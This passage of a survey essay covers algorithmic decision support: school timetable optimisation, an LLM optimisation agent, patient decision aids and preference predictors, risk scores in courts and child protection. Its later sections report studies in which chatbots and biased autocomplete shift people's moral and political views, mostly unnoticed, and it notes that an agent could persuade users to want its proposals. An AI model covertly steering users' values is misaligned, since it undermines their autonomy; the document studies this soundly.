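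The team began with a problem that Lian calls a chicken-and-egg dilemma in an earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Officials know what a timetable must achieve but can't compute one, and the researchers who can don't know enough about the district. If officials must send each question to the researchers and wait a day for the answer, 30 questions take a month, however fast the program runs. If they can run it themselves, they may get through all 30 in an afternoon. In the team's mathematical model of such projects, too, reducing how much two teams depend on each other matters more than making either team faster.

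The researchers therefore used a simpler, less precise estimate of transport costs, which let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. UVA Darden reports that Delarue wanted timetables that were "good enough" rather than "the best". The researchers generated a few thousand timetables that cost little more than the cheapest one and built a tool in a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes to set constraints, and the tool returned the best timetables that met them.

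Officials could compare transport costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Boston's four goals had not covered disruption. The timetable San Francisco chose also lined up the finishing times of many neighbouring elementary schools so that their teachers could train together, which a search for the cheapest timetable would not have taken into account.

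The new timetable took effect in August 2021. Every school was to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, instead of at one of 18 or 19 times. Delarue, Lian and Martin report that the project updated the schedules of all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year. The district had expected to save about $3 million.

Start times hardly changed at many schools, however. In a press release, the San Francisco Unified School District gave figures covering 127 schools (SFUSD, 2021). Start times stayed the same at 48 of them and moved by less than 10 minutes at nine, by 15 to 30 minutes at 18, by 40 to 50 minutes at 37, and by an hour or more at 15. The median change was therefore between 15 and 30 minutes across all these schools, and between 40 and 50 minutes among those whose start times changed.

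### Who liked the new hours

In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff. Delarue, Lian and Martin put the number surveyed at approximately 27,000 and treat the survey as evidence that their approach worked. INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. The survey covered only elementary schools and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade (SFUSD (2022)), so it left out the high schools, whose students the state law was mainly meant to help.

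In Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student on Delarue's project counted 6,304 responses. The larger figure may be the number of people invited, in which case about 23 per cent replied. The average answer was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), with 3 as neutral. Adjusting the sample to match the district's population barely changed this. Such an adjustment can correct for differences in response by ethnicity or school, but not for the possibility that pleased or angry parents were more likely to reply.

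| Group | Average satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Received first-choice start time | 4.09 |
| Received second choice | 2.73 |
| Received third choice | 1.84 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Two or more races | 3.25 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |

The averages for the smallest ethnic groups may be partly due to chance. African American parents were less satisfied than others even when they got their first choice, so worse hours do not fully explain their lower average.

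The largest differences in satisfaction were between parents who got the start time they wanted and those who did not. If everyone belonged to one of the three choice groups, an overall average of 3.26 means that between 39 and 63 per cent got their first choice. Parents were also less satisfied with later starts, by an average of 0.031 points for each additional minute, or about 1.6 points for 50 minutes.

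These results show that more people liked their new hours than disliked them. They are much weaker evidence for the tool, because a parent who got the start time they wanted would probably have been satisfied however the district chose it. A parent unhappy with a 9:30 start is also unlikely to feel better because an official looked through thousands of alternatives.

### How far the comparison goes

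| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | District policy | State law |
| Schools with a new start time | 85% | 62% (79 of 127) |
| Schools moving by an hour or more | At least 42% | 12% (15 of 127) |
| Time to compute a timetable | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Who explored the options | Researchers, for the district | Officials |
| Outcome | Withdrawn | Adopted |

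The 42 per cent figure for Boston assumes that the one-hour median covers only the schools that would have changed. If the median covers all schools, the figure is at least 50 per cent.

San Francisco had advantages unrelated to its spreadsheet. Under the law, opponents could not simply defend the old high school hours. The pandemic had also interrupted families' routines. In May 2021 the district pointed out that no school had used its old schedule for over a year, so families would have to reorganise their mornings anyway. In Boston, by contrast, families had arranged their jobs and childcare around hours still in force.

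The smaller changes in San Francisco are harder to interpret. They would probably have caused less opposition with or without the tool. But the tool may have helped keep them small, since officials could see how much disruption each timetable would cause. The team and the officials could also learn from Boston's failure, so they might have been more careful whatever method they used.

Boston's researchers examined tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district considered several scenarios before it picked one, so a lack of exploration does not explain Boston's failure. A narrower difference between the districts is that San Francisco's officials could ask their own questions and get quick answers.

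Accounts differ on who used the San Francisco tool. Drossman and colleagues include principals and parents among the users, while UVA Darden and INFORMS describe a tool for policymakers and district leaders. Goodman and Ito had recommended that Boston let the public explore the model. If most families never used the San Francisco tool, the district did not test that approach. Whether officials should have made the choice for those families is a separate question of legitimacy.

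The Boston case shows that a long consultation and a unanimous vote on goals do not guarantee that families will accept the resulting timetable. In San Francisco, officials with no training in optimisation found a workable timetable among thousands and put it into effect. The two cities differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to reveal how much the tool contributed. A comparison within California would be more informative, because the same law applied to most districts there. Researchers could have offered the tool to some districts and not to others, then compared costs, disruption and complaints.

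### Talking to the optimiser

San Francisco needed a research team to build its spreadsheet, and most districts cannot afford such a team. In an April 2026 study, Drossman and colleagues examine a possible substitute, which they call an optimisation agent. It is a language model that sets up an optimisation problem, runs the software that solves it and discusses the results in ordinary language.

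Testing such agents on real officials would be slow and hard to repeat, so the researchers used other language models to play principals, parents and transport coordinators. Each simulated user had a hidden formula for scoring timetables,

U(s) = −αℓ(s) − βd(s) + g(s).

Here ℓ(s) is the largest number of students who start at the same time, which stands in for bus costs, and d(s) is the average change in start time across schools. The term g(s) adds points for particular schools starting at the times the user prefers. A coordinator might have a high α, while a parent might have a high β and care most about one school. The users never revealed the formula; some spoke vaguely about difficult mornings, and others gave targets, such as keeping the largest group below 2,100 students. That target is demanding because an even split of the 5,857 students among three start times would put about 1,950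 in each group.

The researchers generated nearly 3,500 conversations. Users reached their best timetable in 65 per cent of conversations, but in single exchanges they did so only 17 per cent of the time, even when they tried to explain everything in their first message. This supports the case for interaction, since people's written descriptions of what they want are often incomplete.

The more structured agents found better timetables in fewer exchanges. The simplest of the four versions was a general-purpose chatbot that wrote its own code. The most structured had instructions about the school problem and four fixed operations: set or forbid a school's start time, change the weight of an objective, put a limit on an objective, and remove a constraint. General-purpose chatbots sometimes tried to list timetables instead of using optimisation software, or made hidden mistakes in the optimisation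 model. An official can easily check whether a school starts at 8:40, but is unlikely to notice that the program has calculated the bus load wrongly. The gap between the designs narrowed as the underlying language models improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and it may be narrower still with the stronger models released since.

Fixed operations prevent many errors, but they also limit what people can easily ask for. Boston parents wanted their children's schools to start at compatible times. A parent can't request this directly with any of the four operations and would have to fix each school's start time separately. Whoever designs the operations therefore makes some of the value judgements that an analyst makes when choosing objectives.

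The study's main limitation is that the simulated users had fixed preferences. They might discover some of these only by reacting to proposals, but the formula did not change. Real people may still be working out what they value. A committee member who first hears about the cost of after-school care halfway through the process may start to care about something new, so no timetable was "best" for that member from the start. The 65 per cent figure does not apply to such choices. The test would also fail to detect an agent that persuaded people to want whatever it had proposed, because nothing the agent wrote could change a simulated user's formula.

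Each conversation also served only one person, so the study does not test how an agent could help a school board choose a single timetable for parents who want different ones.

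## Personal choices and patient decision aids

Choosing a treatment can be hard even though the patient does not have to reconcile the wishes of many people. Doctors call a decision "preference-sensitive" when more than one treatment is reasonable and the right one depends on how the patient values the possible outcomes. Trials can show how often a treatment causes incontinence, but not how much it would matter to a particular person.

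### Three options for early prostate cancer

A man whose prostate cancer has not spread can have the prostate removed, have radiotherapy, or leave the cancer alone while doctors check it regularly and treat it if it grows. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men to these options. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports what happened to the cancer over a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) reports the side effects the men described.

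| Outcome (% of men) | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Wore pads for urine leakage, years 7–12 | 9–11 | 18–24 | 3–8 |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Got up at least twice a night to urinate, year 12 | 47 | 34 | 48 |
| Had faecal leakage, year 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

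The differences in deaths from prostate cancer are small enough to be due to chance. On the other outcomes, no option is better than another in every respect. Compared with monitoring, surgery left about five fewer men in every 100 with cancer that had spread, but roughly 7 to 15 more wearing pads. By year 12, only 13 to 17 per cent of men in any group had firm erections, so a man who chooses monitoring to protect his sex life mainly gains some extra years of it.

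These figures describe the groups the trial assigned the men to, not the treatment each man eventually had. By year 12, 59 per cent of the monitoring group had had surgery, radiotherapy or a similar treatment. A man who never needs treatment avoids its side effects.

The figures are also a poor guide for men with low-risk cancer. Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, note that more than a third of the men in ProtecT had intermediate- or high-risk cancer, and that the trial monitored men mainly with blood tests. Doctors now add scans and repeat biopsies, an approach called "active surveillance". In one group of 2,155 men under active surveillance, 90 per cent had the lowest grade of cancer. The group's estimated ten-year risk was 1.4 per cent for the cancer spreading and 0.1 per cent for dying from it, although 49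 per cent had treatment in that time. Results may be worse in ordinary practice. Among 21,282 men in Ontario with low-grade cancer, survival from the disease was about one percentage point lower with surveillance than with immediate treatment, though other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues call surveillance the preferred first step for suitable men with low-risk cancer. Better evidence has therefore made this decision less open, much as Gorry and Morton expected of unstructured decisions in general. But a man who would find years of biopsies and waiting unbearable may still have good reason to choose treatment.

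### What a decision aid does

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that prepares someone for such a choice. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* is a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. According to its 2024 edition, an aid must at least make the decision explicit, give evidence about the options and their benefits and harms, and help people clarify their values.

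For the man with prostate cancer, the first part would explain that he does not have to accept treatment now. The second would give him figures like those in the table, preferably for men with a cancer like his. The third, called values clarification, might ask him to rate how much each outcome matters to him, or to say which of two outcomes he would rather avoid. This is a simple kind of elicitation, but it does not have to produce weights, unlike the organ allocation exercises. It is meant to help him think and give him something to discuss with his doctor.

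The Cochrane review covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of an aid | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | High |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | High |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | High |
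| Conflict from being unclear about values | 7.9 points lower | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer people | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | Moderate |

"Decisional conflict" is a questionnaire score from 0 to 100 for how unsure, uninformed and unsupported people feel. "Moderate" certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. If 40 in every 100 people would choose in line with their values without an aid, an estimated 70 would do so with one (margin of error 58 to 85).

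Decision aids clearly help people understand their options, but they seem to add less where counselling is already good. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*, a randomised trial from 2025, found no clear reduction in decisional conflict compared with good standard care, and women in both groups felt equally well informed. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* (2026), patients' average decisional conflict fell to about 10 points after counselling whether or not they had used the aid, which left little for the aid to improve. The aid did reduce conflict among their caregivers.

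The finding on regret is harder to interpret because regret depends on luck as well as the quality of the decision. A man who chooses surveillance for good reasons may still regret it if his cancer spreads. A more direct test would be whether patients got the outcomes they had said they cared about, but according to the trade publication NZ Doctor, none of the 209 trials measured this.

### When a choice matches a patient's values

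To count matches, researchers need a rule that says which treatments suit which values. Pozzar, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions*, used data from a randomised trial of an American web-based aid. Before seeing the aid, men rated how much possible bladder, bowel and sexual problems influenced their decision, from "no influence" to "a lot of influence". The researchers then applied this rule:

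- If none of the three problems had a lot of influence, any treatment was a match.
- If only bowel problems did, surgery and surveillance were matches.
- If bladder or sexual problems did, only surveillance was a match.

By this rule, 137 of 224 men (61 per cent) chose a treatment that matched their values. The aid made no detectable difference. Of the 110 men who received it, 64 made a matching choice, compared with 73 of the 114 who did not receive it.

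Under the rule, surveillance matches every possible set of answers, so a leaflet that told everyone to choose surveillance would score 100 per cent if they all obeyed. The rule also leaves out length of life, although three-quarters of the men said that their life expectancy had a lot of influence. A man who cares about his sex life but even more about removing the cancer might sensibly choose surgery, which the rule would count as a mismatch. Pozzar and colleagues conclude that side effects may not be the main concern for some patients, and that researchers should ask how much each value matters relative to the others.

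Even with a better rule, the aid may change the values against which researchers judge the choice. Suppose an aid describes urine leakage in vivid detail and mentions the spread of cancer in one line. Its readers may come to fear leakage most and choose surveillance. If researchers ask about values afterwards, nearly every choice will match the values reported, and an aid with the opposite emphasis could score just as well even though its readers choose surgery. If researchers ask beforehand, as in this trial, they avoid rewarding such influence, but they count it as a failure when a man learns something important and changes his mind for good reason.

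It is desirable for a decision aid to have some influence on patients' views, since a man who has never heard of a side effect can hardly have a considered view of it. To test whether an aid influences patients more than this, researchers could vary its wording and repeat the questions some weeks later, as analysts can when they survey people about organ allocation.

### Personal predictions and language models

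Newer aids replace the average patient's risks with an estimate for the person using them. Predict Prostate, for example, estimates a man's chances of survival with and without immediate treatment. This gives him better information, but he still has to weigh the options himself. There is still little evidence about how the tool affects decisions. In *Utilisation and impact of predict prostate on decision‐making among clinicians and patients*, Pandiaraja, Pryle and colleagues looked back at its use in one specialist hospital and saw strong potential, but they note that nobody there had yet assessed long-term regret or whether patients had chosen appropriately.

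Other recent studies of digital aids have mostly measured how people feel about deciding. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* (2026) reports that German patients had less conflict and distress and better knowledge after using an online aid. It compared the same patients before and after use, so talking to doctors or the passage of time could explain part of the change. *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid* (2025) is stronger evidence because it was a randomised trial, conducted with people in Hong Kong choosing between face-to-face and internet-based therapy for depression. The aid reduced decisional conflict and brought people closer to a decision, but they were no more satisfied with the decision they made.

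Language models can propose treatments as well as provide information. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) describes a tool that uses a patient's preferences and clinical data to produce up to two drug treatment plans for this joint disease, which begins in childhood. In a feasibility study, specialists and another language model evaluated the tool, and patients gave their views on it. Showing that it improves choices or reduces regret would require a different kind of study. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) finds a similar gap in surgery between the technical performance of such systems and the evidence that they benefit patients.

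A tool of this kind weighs the patient's preferences before it presents the plans. The patient can reject both, but may not know that a slightly different answer to one question would have produced a third. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a way to examine this weighing. The researchers gave four language models clinical cases in 13 versions. One version stated no preferences, and the others each added a sentence from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than its length. Each model rated its recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive) and indicated whether the patient's values had influenced it. Comparing the ratings across versions is a better check than the model's own indication, but it cannot show how far a rating should move. Whether the quality-of-life sentence should lower a 4 to a 3 or to a 1 depends on how strongly the patient feels,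 which one sentence does not establish.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when an important decision is due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). Few have left an advance directive (written instructions). A relative or other surrogate then has to decide, usually by trying to choose as the patient would have. Many surrogates find this distressing. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes 16 studies that asked people what they would want in imagined emergencies and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Reviews of such studies find that surrogates guess wrongly about a third of the time.

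In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various situations, and a statistical model would use the answers to estimate what a patient of a given age, sex, religion and background would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personal version. They would train a language model further on the patient's emails, medical records and other writing to produce a "digital psychological twin" that doctors and relatives could question.

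The main argument for both versions is accuracy. If a surrogate's task is to choose what the patient would have chosen, and a program does this more often, then using it gives more people the treatment they would have wanted. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested the idea on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. Its models predicted with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy whether someone would want resuscitation after their heart stopped, and did better than the participants' own partners. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), reports about 70 per cent accuracy for GPT-4, an older language model, when it was given a sample of each patient's other choices. Newer models may do better, but people's own answers vary from one day to the next, as the kidney experiments showed, which limits how accurate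 any predictor can be.

An accuracy of 70 per cent is only slightly better than the two-thirds that surrogates typically achieve. It also needs to be compared with a baseline, because if 65 in every 100 people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time. And, as with a risk score, somebody would have to decide how to weigh withholding resuscitation from someone who wanted it against forcing it on someone who did not.

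Nobody can fully check a prediction of what a patient would want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues accept that a patient who dies cannot confirm the prediction, and that one who recovers may have changed. They recommend testing predictors against surrogates on imagined cases. This is a fair comparison, but it assumes that people know what they would want in a real case.

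### The autonomy objection

Critics argue that even a perfectly accurate predictor of a patient's wishes could fail to respect the patient. One reason is that it may reach the right answer on grounds the patient would have rejected. A woman who would refuse a feeding tube because of her beliefs about dignity might not want doctors to base the decision on what most women her age would choose. Another reason is that people care about who decides. A father might want his daughter to make the decision even if a program would guess his wishes better.

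The personal version partly answers the first point, because it draws on the patient's own words. Earp and colleagues suggest that it could also predict how the patient would have wanted the decision made. This suggestion is less convincing, because it relies on the predictor to establish whether the patient would have accepted its use.

Marchegiani, in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), poses a dilemma for the personal version. If the patient's writing contains clear statements about treatment, relatives should read those statements with their date and context, which are lost when a model is trained on them. If it contains none, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing, in a style that sounds like the patient. She proposes instead a search program that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word. The dilemma overlooks an intermediate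 case, in which hundreds of remarks each reveal little but together suggest a settled attitude. A model might detect this attitude where a relative could not. Even so, the search program has the advantage of letting the family see how weak the evidence is.

Funer and Hempeler make a deeper objection, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Writing an advance directive is a choice, like signing a will, so the directive is more than evidence of what someone prefers, which is all a prediction can be, however accurate. The objection does not count against using predictors when no directive exists, since a surrogate's guess is also only evidence. It does mean that helping people to state their wishes in time should come first, although many efforts to do so have had little success.

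Rid and Wendler described three roles for a predictor. Its prediction could be one thing for doctors and relatives to discuss, with the surrogate still weighing the evidence. It could be a "weak default", which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects. An exhausted relative who says nothing would then, in practice, let the program decide. Or it could be a "strong default", which doctors follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. In that role, even the surrogate's objection may not be enough to override it. Others have proposed giving a program the authority to decide when a patient has no legal surrogate.

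In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a main theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some surrogates also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

Earp and colleagues also report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that the same software could draft an advance directive while the person is still well. The person could then correct any mistakes and sign it, which would make it their own choice. Some people would probably sign without reading closely, so a doctor would need to go through the draft with them.

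## How algorithmic advice changes what people weigh

Algorithmic advice can change how much weight people give to different considerations. A judge who reads a risk score may give more weight to what the score measures, and a parent who talks a decision over with a chatbot may adopt the values that its advice expresses. People also sometimes follow advice that is factually wrong, but better evidence can expose that mistake. Changes in what people weigh are harder to detect, because no later evidence will show that a person weighed things wrongly.

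### Following wrong advice

Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased program's answer. They changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when the program disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. The question has a correct answer, so researchers can count how many changes were mistakes.

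*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a program recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, but that figure does not show whether the judge relied on the program too much or too little. The recommendation combines three risk scores with other information, including how much misbehaviour the local authorities will tolerate, so a judge who departs from it may think the scores are wrong, or may accept them and tolerate more risk.

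### Risk scores and the weight of risk

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, treat such a decision as two steps. A person first estimates the risk, then weighs it against other considerations, such as the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how people weigh it.

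To test this, Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people online. They assigned 1,040 to consider defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 to consider applications for government home improvement loans, which help people who cannot get affordable loans from banks. Half of each group saw a program's estimate of the risk, with no suggested decision. About three-quarters of the participants made decisions, and the rest only estimated risks. The researchers separated the two tasks because asking people to estimate a risk might itself make them worry about it. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a measure of the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

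This let them compare decisions at the same perceived risk. They fitted the formula

log-odds of a refusal = a + b × r,

where r is the perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points. For loans, a was −4.15 and b was 0.60 without the program's estimate, and −3.41 and 0.65 with it. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent therefore had a 9 per cent chance of rejection from people who had not seen the program's estimate, and a 19 per cent chance from people who had.

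The program cut the average estimate of an applicant's risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, but the rejection rate stayed at about 22 or 23 per cent. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9 per cent if the program had changed only the estimates. It was 23.2 per cent when the simulations also included the change in weighting.

In bail decisions, participants who saw the risk score became more lenient towards defendants whose perceived risk was below about 42 per cent and harsher towards those above it. Detention fell overall, but in the simulations the change in weighting also widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants did not seem to notice that they were weighing risk differently. Those who saw the score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did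 not.

The participants were not officials, and they made 30 quick decisions about people described in a few lines. Only those who estimated risks earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them an extra reason to copy the program's figure. If the decision-makers did not fully believe the low figures, they perceived more risk than was assumed in the calculation, and some of their apparent caution was distrust of the program. This explanation fits the flat rejection rate for loans about as well as Green and Chen's does, but it fits the bail results less well, because the score barely changed the average estimate in the bail task.

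### What judges did with scores

Kentucky provides better evidence about real decisions. Its judges already knew whether a program rated each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that about 90 per cent of cases fell into those two categories just before the law, but judges had released only 32 per cent of those defendants without money bail.

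Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases just below the high-risk cut-off with cases just above it, before and after the law. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50 per cent for defendants near the cut-off, although the risk predictions had not changed. Albright's explanation is that, under the law, a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a violent crime.

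A judge who gives a mistaken release six times as much weight as unnecessary bail will require bail when the risk is above about 14 per cent. If shared blame reduces the ratio to three to one, the threshold rises to 25 per cent, and a defendant with a 20 per cent risk is released without bail, even if the judge's moral views have not changed. The data are consistent with this account but do not prove it, since some judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who handled more cases with Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation.

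Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison, but judges continued to act on a value that conflicted with the scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that offenders who narrowly qualified for a recommendation of an alternative to jail or prison received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than those who narrowly missed it. But fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative avoided jail or prison.

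Judges were especially lenient towards young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more often. If judges had fully followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Judges' actual use of the scores raised it by 4 points. Virginia's courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, and a prediction of reoffending does not measure blame. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time.

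Judges can also cite a score to support a decision they would have made for other reasons, in which case the score changes their explanation more than the decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in pretrial hearings, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, selectively cited scores to justify punitive conditions.

### Two trials in child protection

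The Kentucky and Virginia studies relied on changes in policy, but two recent trials randomly assigned access to risk scores. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of American social workers who had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a report about a child. For some of the 4,681 reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would later enter foster care.

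Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent. The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to matters the score left out, such as who lived in the household and what had changed recently. This is nearly the opposite of what Green and Chen found. One possible reason is that the score summarised a family's past records, which the workers would otherwise have spent their time searching. They also decided in groups and had information the program lacked.

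The score had a more direct effect in Northampton County, where Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026) ran a 14-month trial with 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

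Neither result shows whether the score changed how people weighed a child's safety against keeping a family together. Supervisors in Northampton County may have kept the same values but recognised more of the dangerous cases. To tell the difference, researchers would also need to compare the supervisors' own estimates of risk with their decisions, as Green and Chen designed their experiment to do.

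### Chatbots that argue for a moral view

A risk score affects values indirectly, by drawing attention to one consideration, while a language model can produce explicit arguments for a value. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One followed deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, and the other followed utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their effect on overall well-being.

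In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act produced the better overall outcome, so utilitarianism and deontology conflicted. In the other half it did not, so both theories rejected it. If a person rejects the harm in a share c of the dilemmas where the theories agree and a share i of those where they conflict, the standard method scores the person's utilitarian inclination as U = c − i and their deontological inclination as D = i/(1 − U). Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the theories agree and five of the ten where they conflict has U = 0.4 and D = 0.83.

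People moved towards the principles of the chatbot they had talked to. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. But participants faced the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers instead of changing their principles.

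A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group that used no chatbot. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot strengthened deontological inclinations, which Lyu and colleagues link to lower support for the policies. The utilitarian chatbot changed people's inclinations but had no consistent effect on their policy views. The finding about lower support relies on a statistical link between moral inclinations and policy views, so it is weaker evidence than the change in inclinations.

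*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could make the same people's moral judgements both stricter and more lenient. The 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above 5 and for a stricter view when it was below 5. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after arguments for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 after arguments for leniency. Both changes were still present two weeks later among those who returned.

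The design makes these figures hard to interpret, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Ratings of the comparison scenarios started near the middle, at 5.4, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice that a chatbot is taking sides and still like it.

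People may defer to a chatbot even when it gives no reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants considered whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ChatGPT's advice influenced their answers whether or not it included an argument.

Lyu and Teng instructed their chatbots to persuade or to follow one moral theory. Their results show how much influence is possible, but an ordinary conversation with a model meant to be balanced may influence people less.

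### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without seeming to advise them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

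Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found a similar effect across two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom did not notice the bias (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024). Science News, covering the study's publication in March 2026, reported that the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The news aggregator Particle.news puts the shift at about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale and reports that warning people about the bias made little difference (*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*).

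*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. They were like a school board that votes freely on a list of timetables after an analyst has left some out. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it explains why people might feel that an opinion was their own all along.

AI writing assistance also affects how readers see a writer's values. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write about political issues with and without AI help, and 11,091 others to read what they wrote. Readers judged the writers to be more opinionated when they had used AI. Many writers objected to such distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. A school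 board that reads AI-assisted letters from parents could therefore overestimate how strongly the parents feel, and give their objections more weight than the parents would.

### One recommendation, several options, or evidence

If a recommendation can lead people to adopt the standard built into it, a tool might do less harm if it made no recommendation. Judges in Kentucky responded to a recommendation even though they already had the prediction it was based on, so the form of the advice matters.

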